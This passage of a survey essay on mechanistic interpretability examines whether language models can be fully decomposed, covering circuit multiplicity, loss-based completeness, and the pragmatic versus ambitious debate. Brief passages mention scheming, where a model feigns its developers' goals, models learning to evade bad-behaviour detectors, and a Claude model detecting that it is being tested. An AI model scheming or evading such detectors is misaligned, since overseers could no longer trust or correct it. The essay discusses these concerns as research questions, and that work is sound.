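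An explanation could predict every top token correctly and still leave out entropy neurons, so researchers also need to compare probabilities. It is less clear how much these neurons matter on average. Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to work with constant divisors, which stops entropy neurons from acting through normalisation. The loss was only about 0.07 nats higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. Either lowering confidence through normalisation does little to reduce loss on ordinary text, or the model learned to lower its confidence in another way.

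### The weights left out

Parameter decomposition comes closest to covering every weight, but Bushnaq and colleagues applied it only to the attention and MLP matrices. The model's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and those 24 matrices hold about 28 million of its 67 million parameters. The decomposition therefore leaves out more than half of the parameters, which are in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back.

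The embedding and unembedding tables do more than look up tokens. Acharya and colleagues found that a word's embedding already carries much of the information about its last letter. Entropy neurons depend on directions that the unembedding hardly uses, which look like waste to anyone who studies that matrix alone. A complete account would have to explain the embedding, the unembedding and the normalisation together with the layers that use them.

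### Interactions between parts

A neuron's output depends on the sum of its inputs, so two inputs can have an effect together that neither has alone. Suppose a neuron outputs whatever part of its input exceeds 1, and two earlier parts each supply 0.6. The output is zero with only one of them and 0.2 with both. A list of each part's separate influence would leave out this joint effect.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested for interactions in groups of 12 neurons, small enough that all 4,096 subsets can be tried. The models answered questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from a simpler question whose answer is the intermediate step, in this case Simba. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model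 prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same with 12 random neurons never did.

The neurons' effects were nearly additive. In Qwen3-1.7B, only 4 of 726 pairs had a joint effect clearly different from the sum of their separate effects, and the other two models were similar. Larger groups had about 80% of the effect that addition would predict, perhaps because of many interactions too small for the experiment to detect. This is encouraging, but Yavuz changed neurons only at the last token of the prompt, so the result doesn't cover interactions across positions. Bushnaq and colleagues' graphs connect pieces at different positions, but they estimate only how strongly one piece influences another on a particular prompt, not the general rule by which a neuron combines its inputs.

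### Running an explanation

A map of influence shows which parts affect a prediction and how strongly. A researcher who also understands what the parts compute should be able to write that computation as a program, replace the parts with it and get the same predictions.

In the 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Neel Nanda, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris roughly estimate, based partly on causal scrubbing, that replacing induction heads with code that performs strict induction would recover 10% to 20% of what the heads contribute to lowering the loss. Nanda's best example is the copy suppression head in GPT-2 Small. When researchers restricted the head to behaviour resembling copy suppression, it kept 77% of its benefit on ordinary text. Under a more specific account of what the head does, it kept 30% to 40%.

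In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao recommends a similar test for features. A person describes when a feature should be active, a simulator works out its activations from that description alone, and researchers insert the simulated values into the model. Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, says every current method scores zero on the strongest tests of this kind that researchers can devise.

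The replacement models in the previous section produce predictions from learned numbers rather than from anything a person has written down. Parameter decomposition also relies on a large, unexplained network to select the pieces. A low loss for such a model shows that the pieces are enough to predict text well, but not that anyone understands them.

### Combining explanations and moving to new text

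An explanation of one prediction is more useful if the same parts do the same job in other predictions. The 12 neurons that Yavuz selected for each question had similar effects when the question was rephrased, but much weaker effects on other questions. We would expect this if the neurons carry information about a particular subject. A general account would then need many such groups and a rule for when each one applies.

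A part's effect can also transfer widely because the part does nothing specific. In a second experiment, Yavuz chose 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that mattered for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead over the alternative by 27%, and by 24% on questions not used to choose them. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The answer depended on this constant signal, and there was no evidence that the neurons held information about any particular city. The usual control, zeroing random neurons, would not have revealed this.

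One commenter on Gao's post asks whether researchers might explain every small region of the data without explaining the whole. Nguyen's n-gram rules come close to this, since nobody can tell in advance which rule applies.

The form of an explanation affects how well it applies to unfamiliar text. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that functions fitted to a model's activations differ in form from the network itself, so it is hard to use them to predict the model's behavior on other kinds of text. Sharkey and colleagues note that the features a sparse dictionary finds depend on the data it was trained on. Weight pieces avoid part of this problem because they add up to the same weights whatever the text, but the estimates of which pieces matter still depend on training data, since they come from a network trained on the Pile. A good test would be to predict how the model will fail on a new kind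 of text. Gao and colleagues did something like this for nested lists in code, but only for one small circuit.

### Length

Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition has 9,972 live pieces. A piece takes 1,536 numbers to specify if it comes from a square attention matrix and 3,840 if it comes from an MLP matrix. Together the pieces take between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the original matrices, so as a list of numbers the decomposition is not clearly shorter than the model.

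It saves effort in other ways. Understanding one prediction requires looking at only a few hundred pieces, and a sentence may be able to replace a piece's thousands of numbers. But sentences lose detail, as the figures for the copy suppression head show. Reading every piece of even this very small model would also take about 830 hours, at five minutes per piece.

### Is there one correct decomposition?

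Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual standards for a mechanistic explanation identify a single explanation. They trained networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In it, they found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations per circuit.

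One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both its inputs are false, 0.4 when only one is true, and 1 when both are true. If we count any activation above 0.2 as "true", the neuron computes OR. If we set the threshold at 0.7, it computes AND. Both interpretations fit the neuron's activations, but each leads to a different account of the next layer.

The team also worked in the other direction, writing down two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network where the intermediate steps could be happening. The standard causal test requires that changing a step in the algorithm have the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 placements between them. Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit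 interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

These were toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models might behave differently. Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, presumably because they had less spare capacity, although the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates. This result is encouraging for explaining next-token prediction, because a language model performs an enormous number of tasks with the same weights.

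Even so, the problem does occur in language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that identify the indirect object, penalizing the reuse of connections from circuits they had already found. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, shared only 96, but each preferred the right name in every test example. The team also found a circuit with three connections, and when they excluded any one of these from the search, they still found a good circuit. They conclude that no circuit should count as *the* mechanism for a task.

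The paper's own figures raise doubt that the two circuits are independent mechanisms running side by side. Removing the first circuit cut accuracy to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give, even though the rest of the model still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. So either the second circuit depends on the 96 connections it shares with the first, or it works only when nearly everything else is switched off. As with Chang and Bergen's random weights, choosing which connections to keep may create an ability that those connections don't normally provide.

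Searching for the smallest group of neurons that is enough to change the answer can also make one mechanism look like several. Suppose the right answer leads by 2.5 and each of 12 neurons can reduce that lead by 1. Any three of them can then change the answer, which gives 220 different groups, up to four of which can have no neurons in common, even though there is only one mechanism with 12 equal contributions. Yavuz's results follow this pattern. Separate groups that could each change the answer existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the lead was under 4, compared with 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so this is only suggestive.

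Bayat Makou and colleagues reply most directly to the worry about many circuits. Their 75 circuits for copying looked different but did the same thing, and they found the same pattern on a second task, making verbs agree with their subjects. They recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select. They also warn against testing circuits by keeping every outgoing connection of each selected part, instead of only the connections the search chose. This lenient test raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

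Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes that such differences are harmless. To test whether two competent analysts would submit the same explanation to a regulator, Mahale ran circuit searches on GPT-2 Small, again on indirect objects, with thousands of combinations of published settings. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and where in the model it mostly lies. Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a statement, two chosen at random disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late ones. Even among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs disagreed about location. The circuits also behaved differently, with agreement barely above chance.

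The two findings are compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the same search on different text, while Mahale changed the search itself, including the scoring metric and what replaces the ablated parts. Circuits found by one method may be interchangeable with each other but not with those found by another method. Mahale studied only one task, and more than half of the surviving combinations used the same scoring metric, so the 73% figure may not apply elsewhere.

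Stricter standards should rule out many of these alternatives. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network and to justify whatever it leaves out. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would be enough. The strict ablation test in parameter decomposition is a step toward such standards, but repeated runs of the method still found rather different pieces.

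Sun and Toneva test whether two models work in the same way, without choosing an explanation for either. On indirect objects, their congruity score averaged at least 0.73 within each of the GPT-2 and Pythia families but only 0.13 between them, which matches earlier findings that the families use different circuits. Their method could let a researcher apply an explanation of a small model to a larger one, but the explanation of the small model would still have to be correct.

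More than one decomposition can be acceptable if all of them predict the same result for every experiment, as two formulations of classical mechanics do. The circuits in Mahale's study, however, locate the same behaviour in different layers, so experiments could show that some of them are wrong.

### Is 99.9% of the loss enough?

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Greenblatt thinks researchers need to explain about 99% of GPT-4's improvement over simple word frequencies. He roughly estimates that an explanation covering less than 98% would perform only as well as GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5. The missing 2% could therefore include everything that made GPT-4 more capable and possibly more dangerous.

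An explanation that scores 99.9% can still omit many mechanisms. For the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, 0.1% of the improvement over a uniform guess is about 0.008 nats per token. A mechanism that lowers the loss by 5 nats on one token in 10,000 contributes an average of 0.0005 nats per token, so the explanation could omit about 16 such mechanisms. An explanation could score 100% and still omit mechanisms that never operate on the test text.

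Nanda replies that he suspects most of a stronger model's advantage comes from a few crucial places where it gets the answer right and the weaker model doesn't, rather than from being slightly better everywhere. If so, researchers could look for those places and explain them without accounting for everything else. He also thinks part of the unexplained loss comes from the tests, since ablating a part can disturb normalisation or upset a balance between heads. One of the others answers that the loss may have risen because the explanation is wrong.

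An important mechanism is also easier to miss if it rarely operates. Omitting a mechanism that shapes the model's predictions on much of the text would leave a large gap in the explanation, but omitting one that activates only on a rare trigger would not. Greenblatt is concerned about scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals, and he adds that even a complete explanation might not rule it out. Someone could understand every line of a huge program and still miss what the lines do together.

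A single threshold for the average loss is therefore a poor way to judge whether a decomposition is complete. The participants discuss a better test, which checks whether the parts named in the explanation preserve 80% of a large model's advantage on a task that it can do and a small model can't. They disagree about whether current methods could pass it. A commenter suggests the more modest goal of finding a small set of variables that determines what some part of the model does, whatever happens elsewhere in the model. That would let researchers rule out many possible influences on that part before they have a full explanation.

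### Is completeness worth pursuing?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team no longer aims for a complete decomposition. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team reports that progress towards fully reverse-engineering models, including the team's own progress, has been disappointing, and that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, such as long chains of reasoning and work in complex environments. The team now chooses a concrete problem, tries simple methods such as prompting first, and develops new ones only if those fail. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives an example from Anthropic, where researchers studied whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested. Adding a simple vector to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. According to Wiblin's summary of their interview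 a few months earlier, Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead".

Gao defends the ambitious version. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead, whereas a proper debugger exposes several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future models to differ from current ones, and thinks a method is more likely to keep working on them if people know why it works. Low scores on strict tests don't discourage him, because they give researchers something to improve. As evidence of progress, he notes that the 2022 indirect object circuit used 26 attention heads, while newer circuits explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. He admits the comparison is uneven, since the newer circuits come from models trained to be easy to interpret. His next goal is a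 fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

The strongest objection in the comments on his post is that a model contains too much detail for anyone to understand completely. Looking up only the details relevant to one question doesn't solve the problem, because something elsewhere in the model could invalidate the answer. If researchers settle for answers that are only more reliable than before, the commenter sees little difference from the pragmatic approach. Another commenter argues for keeping the larger goal because a model trained until a simple detector stops finding bad behaviour may instead learn to behave badly in ways the detector misses. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade and could help developers fix the cause. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) takes a position between the two camps and credits the pragmatic side with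 testing its ideas against what models do.

Results from 2026 support both sides. Researchers can now split all the attention and MLP weights of a small language model into pieces and measure how well those pieces predict text, which nobody had done when the two visions appeared. But that model is tiny by current standards, and the studies by Chen and Mahale have made it harder to treat any single circuit as the right one. *AlgZoo*, a January 2026 post that links to Gao's, describes models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that still have no interpretation.

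How much completeness matters depends on the claim. A researcher needs only one well-tested example to show that a model contains a certain mechanism, but showing that it has *no* mechanism of some kind requires an account of everything else the model does, which pragmatic methods aren't designed to provide.
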